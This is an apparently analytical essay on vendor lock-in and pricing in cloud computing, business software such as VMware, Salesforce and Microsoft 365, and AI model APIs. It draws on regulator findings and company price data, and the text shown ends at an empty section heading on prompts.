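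This example fits cloud computing only in part. Cloud prices are public, and a large company can pay someone to study them. Cloud customers do learn to avoid extras such as egress fees, but unlike a hotel guest who avoids the telephone charges and can still stay somewhere else next time, they become more dependent on their provider. Ofcom heard from companies that had designed their systems to keep data from leaving their provider's cloud, and so couldn't use rivals' services that might have suited them better.

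### When dependence is worth accepting

Much of this complexity is useful. One test is whether a customer would still choose a feature if leaving were easy. The online shop would probably still choose a database that Amazon runs, because its own staff don't have to repair it at night. But it gains nothing from having permission rules in a language that no other provider uses. Ofcom suspected that security, access management, monitoring and billing differed between providers more than they needed to. Amazon's storage service, S3, is useful but easier to leave, because several rivals have copied its interface and customers can switch without rewriting much code.

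Hohpe asks customers to weigh how hard a product is to replace against how much more it does for them than the alternatives. He would accept a customer being tied to BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, if they need what it does. He is more wary of ordinary proprietary databases, which are just as hard to leave and rarely earn a company extra revenue.

Hohpe also lists drawbacks of avoiding lock-in beyond the cost of labour and licences. A company that uses only what every provider offers gives up the features it went to the cloud for. Software that hides the differences between providers takes time to learn, can fail, and can create a new dependence. Terraform, a tool for setting up services on many clouds, ties the customer to Terraform, and its scripts still contain many details specific to each provider. Hohpe recommends choosing the level of precaution that minimises the combined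 cost of the precautions and the expected later move. He advised a company that ran its programs on Amazon's own container service not to change to an open-source one, because it was unlikely to leave Amazon and had more urgent work.

Hohpe's arithmetic leaves out the effect on price, however. His $2,500 value for removing a $50,000 switching cost counts only what the customer would save on a move. But a customer who never moves can still pay higher prices because moving is expensive. By the break-even rule, its provider could charge up to $50,000 more than a rival would over the period the customer plans for, so removing the switching cost could be worth up to twenty times Hohpe's figure.

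Hohpe's argument therefore works best for small customers who pay published prices. Their own switching costs hardly affect their bills, as long as the provider still wants to attract new customers. The argument is weaker for a large company that negotiates its own contract, since the provider can estimate how hard that company would find it to leave. Hohpe does recognise that being able to move can help a customer negotiate a lower price. Precautions that take little work make sense for both kinds of customer. For example, the online shop could keep all its database queries in one part of its code, so that its engineers wouldn't have to search the whole program if it ever moved.

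## Did cloud providers raise prices once customers were committed?

Cloud prices fell in the 2010s even as customers grew more dependent on their providers. Openly announced increases were rare until 2022. The largest since then have been for scarce hardware, and few have affected the managed services that are hardest to leave. Profits are stronger evidence that dependence costs customers money. For years Amazon and Microsoft have earned far more on cloud computing than their investors required, so customers have probably received only part of the benefit of falling costs.

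### Ten years of price cuts

AWS (2023) told the CMA that it had cut prices at least 129 times since its launch in 2006, but that count doesn't show how large the cuts were. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2018) measures price changes using quality-adjusted indexes for Amazon's basic processing, storage and database services. The adjustment matters because providers keep replacing their machines. If a new machine costs 10% more to rent than the old one but does 30% more work, the price of a given amount of work has fallen by about 15%.

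The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020) reports earlier estimates that processing prices fell by about half between 2009 and the end of 2016, or roughly 9% a year, while storage prices fell by 70% to 80%, or roughly 15% to 20% a year. The decline sped up at the start of 2014, and from then on prices for all three services fell by more than 10% a year.

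Providers were competing hard for new customers. Around 2013, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were cutting the price of rented machines about every six months, according to Channel Futures' *As Cloud Competitors Keep Cutting Prices*. Revenue from web services grew by 70% in 2015 and 55% in 2016, according to NBER's *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018). Because AWS published one price list for everyone, cuts meant to attract new customers also reached committed ones. Growth has slowed since then, but it is still fast enough to give committed customers some of this protection. UK spending on cloud services rose by nearly 30% a year between 2020 and 2024.

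Some of the cuts had already stopped by 2016. The CMA's *Provisional decision report* (2025) describes price data that AWS gave Ofcom for its 2023 study. AWS's UK list price for standard storage had not changed since November 2016, and its list price for sending data out had not changed since December 2014. Both had been falling before then, and these are the two charges that grow with the data a customer has accumulated. The average list price of rented machines, however, fell between 2016 and 2022, and AWS raised none of those prices between 2019 and 2022.

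### Increases since 2022

In March 2022 Google announced that from October it would charge 50% more for one class of storage, which keeps rarely used data in several regions. Microsoft raised its cloud prices by 9% in pounds and 11% in euros in April 2023, to bring them closer to its dollar prices after both currencies had weakened. In February 2024 AWS began to charge half a cent an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public internet address of the older IPv4 type. Addresses in use had previously been free.

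The increases of 2026 were larger, and several were for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. In January AWS raised the price of GPU capacity reserved in advance by about 15%. One type of machine went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent*. AWS said these prices are dynamic. A few months earlier it had cut the prices of other GPU rentals by up to 45%, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Nebius, which rents out Nvidia chips, raised some of its pay-as-you-go prices from 1 October, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

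OVHcloud, a French provider, announced the steepest rises. From September 2026 its dedicated server prices rose by 51% for current hardware and by as much as 87% for the newest gaming range, according to TechRadar's *OVH Cloud tells users to expect 87% price rise*. Sayer (2026), in *Grand prix*, reports that OVHcloud blamed component costs and applied the rises to both new and existing customers. Microsoft's latest change, in November, followed exchange rates, raising prices in India and lowering them in China and some other markets, according to Hale (2026), in *Microsoft is hiking cloud prices in India*.

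Most of these increases don't look like harvesting, in which a seller charges more where leaving is hard and tries to spare new customers. OVHcloud raised prices for everyone. It is also a small company, and plain rented servers are among the easier cloud products to replace. Its rivals also buy components, so they face the same pressure. Google's storage increase and AWS's address charge fit harvesting better, because customers had already designed their systems around the old prices, but neither shows a general rise in what committed customers pay.

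### What individual products cost

List prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate, so the CMA's *Appendix F* used the prices Microsoft's customers actually paid from 2018 to 2022 for products in its five largest cloud services, which brought in 60% to 70% of Azure's revenue. The CMA adjusted these prices for inflation with an index for information services and gave more weight to products with more revenue.

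Most products in each service became cheaper, but between 30% and 50% became more expensive, and 5% to 10% at least doubled in price. The average price fell for two services, by 30% to 40% and 60% to 70% respectively, and rose for another two, by 70% to 80% and more than 100%. The CMA did not name these services.

The two large rises came mainly from changes in what customers bought. Suppose a customer rents a machine for $10 an hour, and a year later Microsoft replaces it with a new one for $20. The average price has doubled although no product's price has changed. If the new machine does twice the work, the customer has lost nothing. If it does the same work and the old one is no longer on sale, the price has effectively risen. The CMA could not adjust for quality across so many products, so it could not distinguish these two cases.

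Google's list prices moved more in customers' favour. Between 2020 and 2023, the average price fell by 30% to 60% in four of its five largest services and rose by 5% to 10% in the fifth. Google was a challenger with a small market share and years of losses, so it had good reason to price low. AWS could not supply comparable data, though it later submitted its own analysis, in which prices for storage, rented machines and data transfer fell between 2018 and 2024.

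The CMA gave its price analysis limited weight, mainly because it left out costs, which should fall per unit as a cloud provider grows.

### Profits above the cost of capital

To account for costs, the CMA's *Appendix E* compared each company's return on the capital employed in its cloud business with its cost of capital. The return is a year's operating profit divided by the value of the business's assets minus its short-term debts, such as unpaid bills. If the return stays above the cost of capital for many years, something is probably preventing rivals from entering the market and undercutting the incumbents.

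The CMA worked out the cost of capital with a standard formula:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × (market return − risk-free rate)

β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market. Amazon and Microsoft have little long-term debt, so the CMA treated the cost of equity as the whole cost of capital. A company with a β of 1 needs to earn the market return, which the CMA put at 6.2% to 7.5% a year after inflation. Adding inflation of 2.0% to 2.7% gives about 8.3% to 10.4%. Tax of 15% to 20% raises the before-tax requirement to roughly 10% to 13%. The CMA's final range, which it checked against the companies' internal estimates, was 10% to 14%.

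AWS earned at least twice that in most years.

| AWS | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets less estimated short-term debts | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| Return on all assets (a lower bound) | 28% | 29% | 26% | 23% | 26% |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 30% | 29% | 27% | 37% |

Azure's returns were above the cost of capital from 2021 and above 20% in each of the last three years studied. Microsoft's wider Cloud & Enterprise division had returns above 45% every year from 2018 to 2024, but it also sells older products such as Windows Server, so that figure isn't for cloud computing alone. Google Cloud lost 74 cents for every dollar of revenue in 2018 and first made a profit in 2023.

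The table gives a rough idea of how much customers might be overpaying. If a business earns 26% on its assets and its cost of capital is 14%, 12/26, or 46%, of its profit is excess. AWS's profit was 37% of revenue in 2024, so its excess profit was about 17% of revenue. The more generous measure of returns, with a 10% cost of capital, gives about 25%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 11% to 17%. These figures are global and don't account for how competitive prices would affect investment, so they are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of overcharging. The CMA gave only an illustration, in which prices 5% too high would mean UK customers were overpaying by about £500 million a year.

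AWS objected that its returns had fallen from 2021 to 2023, which it took as a sign of fierce competition, and that its advantage came from constant innovation. The CMA answered that the fall was mostly due to heavy new spending on AI, which adds to assets before it adds to profit. Returns rose in 2024, which supports the CMA on this point. The CMA also noted that AWS described its investment in innovation as continuous, so that spending was already included in the capital used to calculate returns.

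AWS's profit margin is weaker evidence of overcharging than its returns. The margin stayed between 25% and 30% from 2017 to 2023, and it would have climbed if AWS had kept every saving. It jumped in 2024, when profit rose from about $25 billion to $40 billion. Judging by the margins, revenue grew by roughly a sixth that year while costs hardly changed. Accounting choices can explain a few percentage points of such a change. When Google extended the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, its cloud margin for 2022 improved from minus 11% to minus 7%, and AWS has revised its own server-life assumptions more than once.

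The evidence suggests that cloud providers passed on many of their savings as costs fell, but not enough to bring profits down to a normal level. It is harder to show that lock-in was the cause. The CMA blamed market concentration and barriers to entry, such as the cost of building data centres, and said that the difficulty of switching made the harm worse. Large providers also have lower unit costs, so they could earn high returns even from customers who were free to leave. The CMA concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power, although AWS has lost market share since 2020 while Microsoft has gained it.

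### Who gets the discounts

Providers can also harvest committed customers without raising prices, by giving discounts only to new ones. Ofcom found that competition brought benefits "especially where providers are competing to attract new customers", a line AWS quoted with approval. This means that rivalry is strongest when a company first moves to the cloud. Ofcom worried that barriers to switching could later let the market leaders entrench their position and "avoid competing vigorously".

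AWS's own figures suggest that discounts have become more important. Its UK list prices for storage and data transfer did not change for years, yet it told Ofcom that the average price customers worldwide paid for each had fallen significantly. If both are right, the later savings must have come from negotiated discounts or from customers moving to cheaper options, and a small company paying list price for standard storage would have missed them. The CMA warned, however, that the two sets of figures differ in scope and are not directly comparable.

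Large customers are better placed to bargain, partly because more of them also use another cloud. Only 7.5% of customers used more than one cloud in 2023, but they accounted for about 41% of spending, according to the CMA's *Appendix I*. Even these customers usually kept most of their spending with one provider.

Discounts have not gone only to new or large buyers. Public price cuts reached everyone in the first decade, and committed-spend agreements are widespread among existing customers. The CMA also decided that free credits were not harming competition, though it thought they could if they grew. The best test would compare what old and new customers of similar size pay for the same service. The CMA's price analysis did not split customers by how long they had been with a provider, so it remains plausible but unproven that discounts favor new customers.

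### Microsoft's licence terms

Some companies were tied to a provider before they bought any cloud services. The CMA found that Microsoft has significant market power in several products that many businesses can't or won't give up: Windows Server, the SQL Server database, Windows 10 and 11, the programming tool Visual Studio, and Microsoft's office suites. Customers use this software on Azure and on rival clouds, so Microsoft sells it to its cloud competitors.

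The price Amazon and Google pay Microsoft for some of its software can be higher than the price Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. Suppose a rented machine costs any provider $60 a month to run, and Microsoft sells the software for $40 to its own customers and $50 to Amazon. Azure can then offer both for $100, while Amazon needs $110 to cover its costs. Amazon would have to run the machine for $10 less to match Azure's price without losing money, and Microsoft collects $50 even when Amazon wins the customer.

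This affects the first purchase as well as later ones. In the two-period model, sellers compete on equal terms for a new customer and give back the profit they expect to make later through introductory discounts. Microsoft's rivals don't compete on equal terms for a company that already depends on Windows Server, so the company may get a smaller introductory discount from Microsoft and still find Azure the cheapest choice.

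The CMA found that customers used some of the products far more on Azure than on AWS or Google Cloud, and thought the licence terms explained at least part of the gap. It also found that Amazon's and Google's margins on services with Microsoft software were consistent with partial foreclosure, meaning that the terms weakened these rivals without driving them out. Microsoft argued that Amazon and Google could compete profitably for this work even under worst-case assumptions, and that the CMA had no representative evidence that customers had suffered. The argument about customer harm has some force because the £500 million figure is hypothetical. The claim about profitability is harder to judge because the CMA kept most of the margin data confidential. In March 2026 the CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software but chose not to open one into cloud services, according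 to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*.

### Customers who stayed and customers who left

AWS (2025) called cloud computing one of the most competitive and fastest-growing sectors of the UK economy and said the CMA's proposed intervention was unwarranted. Many customers also seemed to think little was wrong. In Jigsaw's interviews for the CMA, most participants saw no strong case for switching, and some considered the main providers' services about "80% the same". Those who had switched or used several clouds described egress fees as "a price worth paying".

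Azure customers were similarly relaxed about licences, according to ITPro's *CMA review reveals conflicting views on UK cloud competition*. They generally didn't think licence terms had led them to Azure, though they wanted to keep everything within Microsoft's products. One said that an existing investment in Microsoft software had led the company to its cloud: "It snowballed on its own in a way". Participants recognised that their reliance on Microsoft would be very difficult to undo. The head of Civo, a smaller British cloud provider, told ITPro that the industry was "broken" if businesses accepted high egress fees as worth paying, but he competes with the companies that charge them.

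The interviews are good evidence that customers weren't angry, but weaker evidence that they weren't overpaying. Most interviewees had considered switching only as a hypothetical, and few people would notice that a price that stayed flat should have fallen. Jigsaw recruited from the customer lists of the five largest providers and spoke only to companies that had paid for cloud services in 2022, so it missed any that had left earlier.

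Two firms that did leave saved a great deal. 37signals reported in October 2024 that leaving had cut its cloud bill from $3.2 million a year to $1.3 million, a smaller cut than Voss's figures suggest. Most of the remaining bill was for storage that it had not yet moved. In less than five months, the saving covered the roughly $700,000 it spent on new servers, not counting the time its engineers spent on the move. Dropbox, the file-storage company, moved most of its users' files from Amazon to its own data centres. When it went public in 2018, it reported that the move had lowered its costs over 2016 and 2017 by about $75 million, after paying for the new facilities.

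Both companies had large, steady workloads and strong engineers, so they had less need for the cloud's main advantage, the ability to change how much capacity they rent from hour to hour. Companies like these limit what a provider can charge, because they can buy their own machines even if no rival cloud offers a better price. But the limit is loose, since 37signals was paying about two and a half times its later cloud bill before it moved. The CMA's figure of less than 1% of customers switching each year counts moves between clouds, so it would not include either departure.

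## What happened to the price of business software sold by subscription?

List prices for business software have mostly risen since 2022, while some cloud prices have risen and others have fallen. Salesforce and Microsoft usually raised theirs by about 5% to 15% at a time, and general inflation could account for much of that. Broadcom multiplied some customers' bills after it bought VMware, and inflation can't explain increases that large.

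### VMware after Broadcom bought it

VMware makes software that divides one physical server into many "virtual machines", each of which behaves like a separate computer. Companies mostly run it in their own data centres, so it isn't SaaS. But Broadcom, a maker of chips and software, moved VMware's customers from licences they owned to subscriptions.

Before Broadcom completed its purchase of VMware in November 2023, customers could buy a perpetual licence, which never expired, and pay separately for support and updates. Broadcom then stopped selling perpetual licences and standalone support, and began selling bundles of products by subscription, at higher prices and for longer terms. This account comes from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's (2025) summary of the supermarket chain Tesco's claim against Broadcom. The new contracts run for at least three years, according to Computing's *European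 customers rail against Broadcom's 1,500% VMware price hike*, which covers a report issued jointly with CISPE, a trade body for 37 European cloud companies.

The change raises costs much more for existing customers than for new ones. Suppose a company paid $500,000 for its licences and pays $100,000 a year for support, and the new subscription costs $300,000 a year. For a new customer, the cost over five years rises by 50%, from $1 million to $1.5 million. A company that bought its licences long ago expected to pay $500,000 over the next five years and now has to pay $1.5 million. Broadcom can charge both the same price, but the existing customer also loses most of the value of the licences it already bought.

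The reported increases vary widely. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs roads and waterways, faced a rise of 85%, from €2.1 million to nearly €4 million a year, according to GIXtools' *Dutch court forces Broadcom to support VMware migration after 85% price hike*. Tesco alleges a rise of around 175%, AT&T, the American telephone company, complained of a proposed 1,050% rise, and CISPE cites increases of up to 1,500%. The larger figures deserve more caution because they come from companies that sued Broadcom or from CISPE, which wants the takeover annulled. AT&T settled confidentially, so the price it ended up paying isn't public.

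Most of CISPE's members signed the new contracts. IT Brew's *Broadcom VMware's software licensing practices continue to be critical watchdog reports* (2025) quotes the watchdog as saying that they lacked alternatives, lost their old contracts abruptly and could get rebates for longer commitments. Broadcom interprets its customers' decisions differently. Its technology chief for Europe said that 87% of VMware's 10,000 largest customers had taken the full bundle, and that complaints about cost often came from customers who weren't using all of it, according to Tech Newsday's *Broadcom Defends VMware Price Hikes* (2025). But a customer who can't leave quickly will sign whether or not the bundle is good value. Three-year contracts signed in 2024 end in 2027, and what those customers do then will be better evidence of the bundle's value, because they will have had time to prepare a move.

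Several large customers went to court, mainly to gain time. AT&T sued in August 2024 to keep getting support for licences it already held without having to buy subscriptions (Loeb & Loeb, *AT&T files suit against Broadcom over VMware contract renewal rights*, 2024). The insurer UnitedHealthcare sued over mainframe software from CA, another company Broadcom had bought, less than two weeks before its access was due to end. The Dutch court ordered Broadcom to keep supporting Rijkswaterstaat for the two years it needed to move to other software. Without that order, the agency would have had to pay the new price over that period, about €3.8 million extra in total.

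Rijkswaterstaat's decision to leave VMware also suggests a rough upper limit on its switching cost. If a replacement costs about what VMware used to, staying with VMware would cost the agency nearly €1.9 million a year more, or about €9.5 million over five years. The agency presumably expected the move to cost less than that. Tesco is also moving about 40,000 servers off VMware while it sues Broadcom for more than £100 million, according to The Next Web's *Tesco is migrating 40,000 servers off VMware and suing Broadcom*. Tesco had bought its licences in 2021, with support until 2026 and an option to extend it for four more years.

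A takeover can change prices even if switching costs stay the same. The old owner may have kept prices down to attract new customers, while the new one may care more about income from existing customers. VMware and CA fit this description, but they are only two products with the same owner, so they don't show how often prices rise after software takeovers. Measuring that would require renewal prices from a large sample of acquired products, before and after the sale, and from similar products that kept their owners.

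### Salesforce and Slack

Salesforce, which sells software that companies use to track their customers and sales, raised list prices on 1 August 2025 by an average of 6% for the Enterprise and Unlimited editions of its main products. It attributed the increase to innovation and the value customers received, and did not raise prices for the cheaper Starter and Pro editions. It also added more AI features to the paid plans of Slack, its workplace messaging service, and raised the price of Slack's Business+ plan from $12.50 to $15 per user a month, according to CRN's *Salesforce Reveals Price Raises, New Payment Packages Amid AI Investments*.

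Harvesting would produce this pattern, because customers on the expensive editions have probably customised the most and would find it hardest to leave. But they may also have received most of the new features. The 6% increase itself is unremarkable, because American consumer prices rose by about 5.5% in the two years after Salesforce's previous general increase.

A 6% rise gives customers little reason to leave. If a company pays Salesforce $1 million a year and plans five years ahead, the rise costs it $300,000 over that time, and replacing a heavily customised sales system could easily cost more. The company would stay, and it might well stay after the next increase for the same reason, though four such rises would increase its annual bill by 26%.

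Salesforce has also made Slack harder to combine with rival products. In 2025 it changed the terms for accessing Slack messages so that rivals' search and AI tools could no longer copy and index them in bulk, even if the customer wanted them to. Salesforce presented this as a way to protect customers' data. But the restriction, somewhat like a cloud egress fee, gives a company with ten years of Slack discussions a strong reason to search them with Salesforce's own AI tools.

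### Microsoft 365

Microsoft (2021) announced what it called its first substantive price change since it launched Office 365 a decade earlier. In March 2022, Office 365 E3, a plan for large organisations that combines programs such as Word and Excel with email, file storage and the chat and meeting software Teams, went from $20 to $23 per user a month. Microsoft 365 E3, which adds Windows and security tools, went from $32 to $36. Microsoft cited the 24 apps and more than 1,400 features it had added since 2017.

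Both plans went up by another $3 in July 2026, with existing customers keeping the old price until renewal. Microsoft attributed the rise to security and management tools and to AI features such as its assistant, Copilot Chat (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026*). But it had first announced the AI features as part of existing subscriptions, and customers learned of the price rise only afterwards, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Commercial is Getting More Expensive in 2026*.

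The price list published by Microsoft (2026) makes it possible to compare what each plan gained with how much its price rose.

| Plan | Old price | New price | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office 365 E1 | $10 | $10 | Copilot Chat features; checks on links in emails |
| Business Premium | $22 | $22 | Copilot Chat features; more email storage |
| Microsoft 365 F1 (frontline staff) | $2.25 | $3 | Copilot Chat features |
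| Office 365 E5 | $38 | $41 | Copilot Chat features |
| Microsoft 365 E3 | $36 | $39 | Copilot Chat features; security and device-management tools |

Every plan in the table gained the Copilot Chat features, but the price rises ranged from nothing to 33%. Office 365 E5 customers pay $3 more for additions that E1 customers received, along with the link checks, at no extra charge. The new features therefore can't fully explain the different increases. Microsoft may have been adjusting the gaps between plans, since it had already raised E1's price by 25% in 2022. It may also have judged that large organisations on the expensive plans were the least likely to leave.

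In 2020, before Salesforce bought it, Slack complained to the European Union about Microsoft's bundling of Teams, and Microsoft has since started to sell suites without Teams for less. Microsoft 365 E3 costs $8.55 less per user a month without Teams. Slack's Business+ plan costs $15, so a company that prefers Slack pays $6.45 more than one that accepts Teams. Business Basic, a plan for small companies, costs only $1.60 less without Teams, so the difference there is $13.40. The option helps large customers more than small ones, but both need Slack to be much better than Teams to justify the extra cost.

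Reliable figures for the cost of leaving Microsoft 365 altogether are scarce. The work includes moving email and files, retraining staff, and replacing whatever the company has built on top, such as spreadsheets that run its accounts. In 2026 the CMA hired Jigsaw again to ask British customers what alternatives they had to Microsoft's business software and whether they could switch, according to the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). Earlier responses to the regulator included one from a parish council and another from the public sector about a £60 million bill, according to Adshead's *The £1,100 lock-in* (2026). In October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the regulator to impose rules on bundles and compatibility. It has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

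### A lower price for people who began to cancel

Microsoft let some home subscribers keep the old price, but only if they started to cancel. From October 2024 in Australia, it added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans and raised their annual prices from A$109 to A$159 and from A$139 to A$179. Its emails told subscribers to accept the new price or cancel. Those who clicked "Cancel subscription" reached a page offering a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price, according to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*.

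The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025 for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers by hiding the Microsoft 365 Classic plan, which doesn't include Copilot. The court had not ruled by July 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*. By then, Italian and British regulators had opened similar investigations. In Britain, the Classic plan costs £59.99 a year and the plan with Copilot costs £84.99, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

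Microsoft evidently preferred keeping a departing subscriber at A$109 to losing one at A$159. The threat of leaving therefore limited the price only for people who acted on it. If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid the extra A$40 to A$50, the increase would have brought in A$108 million to A$135 million a year. The real figure is lower, since some subscribers wanted Copilot and others found the Classic plan or left. Poor information mattered as much as lock-in, because moving to the Classic plan took a few clicks. Business customers may get similar treatment in private negotiations, but their contracts are confidential.

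### How much of the increase does lock-in explain?

Whether Microsoft's prices rose faster than inflation depends on the starting date. If Office 365 E3 cost about $20 from 2011, as Microsoft's account implies, its list price rose by 30% in 15 years. The official US consumer price index rose by about 44% between June 2011 and September 2025, so the plan became cheaper after inflation, with many more features. But the entire 30% increase came in less than four and a half years, starting in early 2022, and consumer prices rose by only about 15% from then to September 2025.

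Both comparisons are fair, and they fit different explanations. Microsoft may have been catching up after ten years without a price increase. But a seller that planned to raise prices once customers were locked in would also have waited until growth slowed. Office 365 had more than 300 million paid business seats when Microsoft announced the first increase. Consumer prices are also a poor guide to Microsoft's costs, which are mainly programmers' pay and the running of data centres.

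Lock-in probably explains most of VMware's price increase for customers like Rijkswaterstaat. Two years of inflation can account for only a small part of an 85% rise. The extra products in the bundle might have justified the rest for some customers, but the agency decided that moving was better than paying for them. Lock-in is a weaker explanation for large customers who use the whole bundle.

Many large customers pay less than the list price, as Office Watch's *Microsoft Announces Global Microsoft 365 Price Increases* points out. As with cloud services, the most useful data for narrowing down the price change would therefore be what new and renewing customers of similar size pay for the same plan. The best test of what added features are worth to customers is to offer them the old and new versions side by side. Microsoft could learn from its records how many home subscribers took the Classic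 plan when they could see both prices.

### Why software margins stay high

Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, according to Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack*, an essay on how AI companies might become profitable. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, such as servers and support staff. It doesn't subtract the cost of programmers who write the next version or salespeople who find new customers. A software company can therefore have a 75% gross margin and still lose money, which makes the margin much weaker evidence of overcharging than the returns on capital that the CMA calculated for AWS.

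Narayanan and Kapur give three reasons for these margins. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, customers find it hard to switch, and the program stays useful long enough for the company to spread the cost of writing it over decades. They cite a comparison of replacing enterprise software to "open-heart surgery", because staff have to keep working during the move.

Low copying costs can't explain the margins on their own, because competition would push prices down towards those costs. Carrying one more call over optical fibre also costs almost nothing, but fibre lacked strong switching costs. When companies expanded capacity 186,000-fold in seven years around the late 1990s, prices crashed and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Software sellers avoided this partly because their products differ and customers couldn't easily swap one for another. Switching is harder still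 because staff learn one program's commands and outside developers build add-ons for the systems with the most users.

High margins also make it worthwhile to offer discounts to customers who could credibly leave. Suppose Microsoft earns a 75% gross margin on a plan priced at $36 per user per month, so serving each user costs $9. It would still make money at $20, and would rather accept that price than lose the customer. If most customers could credibly threaten to leave, such discounts would spread and lower the average margin.

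AI features could lower these margins even if customers stay, because the seller pays for every request to a model. At the same invented cost of $9 per user a month, raising the price from $36 to $39 lifts the margin from 75% to 77%. If the new AI features cost another $2 per user a month to run, the margin falls to 72% despite the higher price.

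## What work does it take to move from one AI API to another?

Changing the model behind an application can take a one-line code edit, whereas replacing business software has been compared to "open-heart surgery". Most of the work in switching models is checking that the new one does the job as well as the old one and rewriting the prompts where it doesn't. This probably takes weeks of labour for a medium-sized application. But customers who stay with their provider have to do much of the same work anyway, because AI companies withdraw their models every year or so.

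Suppose a company runs a support assistant that answers questions from 10 million documents of about 500 tokens each. Its software has converted each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. When a customer asks a question, the software converts it too, finds the documents with the closest embeddings, and sends their text to a model along with a prompt, the written instructions for answering. The model's output can also trigger tools that the software runs, such as a function that looks up an order. The table lists the parts of such an application, roughly from easiest to hardest to move.

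| Part | What carries over | What the company must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Cached prompts | Nothing | Nothing by hand, since the new supplier stores them on first use |
| Request format | Most of the code around it | The model's name and some settings |
| Tool definitions | The functions and their descriptions | The supplier's format, and checks that the model picks the right tool |
| Embeddings | The documents | Every embedding, if the embedding model changes |
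| Conversation state | Any text the company kept itself | Code that relied on the supplier's storage |
| Prompts | The rules of the task | Formatting instructions and wording that suited the old model |
| Fine-tuned model | The training examples | The training |
| Tests | The questions and marking rules | Running and marking them |
| Security approval | The company's own standards | The review of the new supplier or model |

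### Caches, request formats and tools

OpenAI charges $3.50 per million fresh tokens for one of its coding models, and $0.35 per million tokens cached from an earlier request. A cache works only with the model that made it, so a new model has to read everything once at full price, which comes to 3.5 cents for a 10,000-token prompt. Changing models halfway through a long task costs more, since re-reading 200,000 tokens costs 70 cents instead of 7. Customers therefore have a reason to finish a task with the model that started it, but little reason to keep using that model afterwards.

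Public code gives a good idea of how much the API request itself has to change. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes made because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn a model. The search linked 5,139 changes with official announcements. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged that 62% were genuine moves away from the old model. Kim adjusted the main estimates accordingly. The typical change added 14 lines across two files.

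The size of the change depended on the type of application. The median was 6 added lines for applications that only sent prompts, 63 for those that used tools, 155 for those that searched stored documents, and 693 for those with a fine-tuned model. The support assistant would probably fall between 63 and 155. Some replacement models also rejected settings that the old ones had accepted, such as a limit on the length of the reply, so changing only the model's name didn't restore service.

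In 94% of cases the programmers had written the model's name directly into the source code. Only 3% already sent their requests through a gateway of the kind Vonk recommends. Kim concludes that a gateway makes the fix smaller, but the median fix added 20 lines with a gateway and 8 without. This may be because applications with gateways are larger. The line counts also leave out testing, which can take a week for 60 lines written in an hour.

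### Documents, conversations and fine-tuned models

Each embedding model produces its own kind of numbers, so embeddings from one cannot be used with another. The model that writes the answers receives ordinary text, not embeddings, so the company can change that model and keep its old embeddings. It has to redo them only if it leaves the supplier of the embedding model or that supplier withdraws the model.

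Recomputing embeddings is inexpensive. Ten million documents of 500 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens. Embedding them costs $100 at the $0.02 per million tokens listed in OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small*, or $650 at the $0.13 listed for the better model in OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large*. At $0.01, the lowest rate in CostBench's *OpenAI Embeddings Pricing Overview*, it would cost $50.

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid this conversion. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, trained a small program to translate new embeddings into the old kind, and reported that it kept 95% to 99% of the search quality of a full conversion. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argued that a customer should compare the translator with the old model instead of the new one. In one typical upgrade, the old model placed 83.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and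 the new one 88.1%. A translator would need 94.7% of the new model's score to match the old model, and the best of the five kinds they tried reached 64%. They also point out that a company can't retire its old index until it has converted every document, so a translator only postpones the work. That may still help a company with hundreds of millions of documents, where conversion occupies specialised chips for days. For the support assistant, it makes more sense to pay the $100 for a full conversion.

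Conversations are easy to move if the application keeps its own copy and sends the relevant part with each request, but harder if the supplier stores them. OpenAI's Assistants API stored them, and when it shut down in August 2026 after a year's notice, its users had to rewrite code instead of just changing a name. In June, OpenAI had also announced that it would stop storing prompts on its platform and close its testing dashboard on 30 November. It told customers to move the prompts into their own code and the tests to another tool, Promptfoo. These changes make work for customers, but those who follow the advice will depend on OpenAI for less.

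Fine-tuning means training a supplier's model further on the customer's own examples. With a closed model, the customer keeps the examples but the supplier keeps the tuned model. Fine-tuning used to be a plausible source of lock-in, but OpenAI is now closing its service. According to a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will run until OpenAI withdraws the base models. Customers who relied on tuning will have to rebuild, either with prompts or with a model they can train elsewhere.

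### How well do prompts carry over?

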